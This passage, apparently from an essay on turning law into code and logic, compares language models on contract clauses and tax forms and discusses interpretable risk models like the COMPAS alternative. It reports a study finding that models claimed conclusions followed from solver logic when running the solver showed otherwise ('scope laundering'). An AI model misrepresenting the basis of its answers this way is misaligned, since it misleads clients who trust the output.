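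| Model | Simple answer | Logic, model answers | Logic, solver answers | Unusable code after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Only Claude did better with the real solver than with a simple answer. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48 per cent of the time. Two of the solver scores are below that, and a third is barely above it. Some of the failures came from unusable code, but code that ran could also misrepresent the clause. In one case, the clause required a party to return materials on request, and the translation added permissions and continuing obligations that were not in the clause.

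The best score in the table, 83 per cent, comes from the method that ran no solver. Wang and colleagues found that models often reported that a statement followed from the clause, or contradicted it, when running the solver on the same logic showed neither. They call this "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen, or 28.6 per cent for Qwen excluding invalid inputs. A client who received such an answer below several lines of logic would have good reason to think the logic had produced it, and would need to ask whether anyone had run the solver.

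Part of the difficulty lies in the law rather than the models. One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this rules out use for any purpose not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause does not establish that it does. Most lawyers would probably still say that the restriction follows. When the researchers relabelled existing examples by the strict standard, they moved 71 from "follows" to "neither". Two trained annotators agreed on 81 per cent of labels, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a statement followed or needed a further assumption.

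Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the answer, and showing that set to a lawyer. She would then have to decide whether this agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which she can do by reading it. This seems better than using the solver to produce a verdict.

### Tax forms

The best recent results come from a part of the law that officials have already broken into small steps. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn American tax forms and their instructions into code, with one function for each box on the form. One function calculates the limit on deducting state and local taxes for 2025. For most taxpayers the limit is $40,000, less 30 per cent of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A couple with an income of $550,000 who paid $30,000 in such taxes can therefore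 deduct $25,000. The function contains the legal reason they cannot deduct the other $5,000.

GPT-6 got 66 per cent of test returns completely right when it worked them out directly with the help of web searches. When it wrote code to calculate them, it got 95 per cent right at the first attempt and 100 per cent after correcting the code against a separate set of worked returns. Judging by the percentages, the direct method was tested on about 50 returns and the code on about 40, but the difference in accuracy is too large for that to matter much. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse at first with code, falling from 64 to 52.5 per cent, then rose to 85 or 95 per cent depending on how the code was repaired.

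A perfect score on these returns does not prove that the code is correct for everyone, because the returns tested only about 73 per cent of its branches. Han and colleagues compared 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions and found seven that could give a different result. Six were the model's mistakes, and the seventh was an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

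Errors in such code are at least easy to locate. On the 2024 forms, one version written by GPT-5.5 got 91 per cent of the boxes right but only 35 per cent of whole returns, mainly because it had mistranslated the line that computes the refund. A programmer can correct that line without changing the others, but could not have repaired Bench-Capon's networks by finding the pension age inside them and changing it.

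The forms also leave the hard questions to the taxpayer. American law lets a business deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", but the solver receives only the amount the taxpayer enters, so it cannot tell whether a trip to Las Vegas was necessary. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification (2026)* observes that work on translating law into logic has treated verification mainly as a technical problem rather than a legal one. Software can confirm that a program runs and that its rules do not conflict, but a lawyer still has to judge whether those rules interpret the law correctly.

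In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) nevertheless go further and propose that a self-driving car apply traffic law through such a chain. They expect a manufacturer sued over an accident to have to explain "each step of legal reasoning" behind the car's decision. A log of rules would help the manufacturer, but every legal step in it could be correct even if the car's camera had mistaken a cyclist for a road sign. The injured cyclist's lawyer would then want an explanation of the camera's mistake.

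### Models that people can read

A lender or a court may have records of past cases but no statute to translate. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and build interpretable ones. An explanation that simplifies an opaque model will be wrong for some people, and a defendant cannot tell whether he is one of them.

Her main example is the prediction of reoffending, the task for which the Wisconsin judge used COMPAS. From records in Broward County, Florida, a computer had learned this model:

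- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reported that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than 130 inputs. Eric Loomis could have checked such a model in a minute, and would have noticed if someone had miscounted his offences. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted correctly about 67 per cent of the time on the same county's records, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS.

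Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models must always be less accurate. She argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful facts, such as ages, debts and convictions. The recidivism results support her, though 67 per cent is a modest standard to match. If an opaque model does predict better on a particular table, its developer should have to show by how much, and the comparison takes little effort.

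The argument is weaker for text, because words are not meaningful facts of this kind. Whether "he left the meeting early" matters depends on the sentences around it. A person or a program must turn the file into facts before a short list of rules can use them, and accuracy tends to be lost at that step. On the SARA questions that need no calculation, the models that answered directly beat the same models working through Prolog by 6 to 16 percentage points. This gap is an imperfect measure of the accuracy lost by making the steps readable, since some of the models had probably seen the questions, but it fits the results on contracts.

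An interpretable model also need not contain legal reasons. The first Florida rule is clear, but it uses only age and sex to predict that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested. A judge who gave those grounds for a longer sentence would have trouble defending them. The rule's advantage is that the man's lawyer can see it and object. Loomis could only suspect that COMPAS worked in a similar way.

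### The price of writing rules

Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Han and colleagues report that Direct File, the American tax authority's own filing program, took more than two years and $16 million to build. OpenTaxSolver, a free program maintained by hand, grew from about 14,100 lines of tax code to about 16,100 between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Language models should make this work cheaper, but someone still has to check what they produce.

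A change to one part of a program can also require unforeseen changes elsewhere. Sergot and colleagues first represented parenthood in their program as one person "is a parent of" another. Then they reached section 47 of the Act, under which a child born outside marriage can become legitimate when the parents marry. Since the Act counted a man as the father only of his legitimate children, a man could become a parent in law years after the birth. They had to add a date to the definition of a parent and revise every rule that used it. They wrote that whether a change was easy was largely a matter of luck.

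The most serious drawback arises where the law deliberately leaves a decision open. Section 3 of the Act gave certain children born abroad twelve months to apply for registration, but allowed the Secretary of State to extend this to six years "in the special circumstances of a particular case". Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the normal period and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides it should. For a child whose family applied after three years, the program can correctly report that the outcome depends on that decision.

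To decide 10,000 applications more quickly, an agency could list the special circumstances from past cases, such as a parent's illness or a war, and let the program apply the list. Every family would then get a definite answer with a complete proof. But a family that missed the deadline because a consulate lost its papers would be refused if lost papers were not on the list, and the proof would not show that the Act had left the question open. English law generally does not allow an authority to apply its policy so rigidly that it refuses to listen to someone with a new argument.
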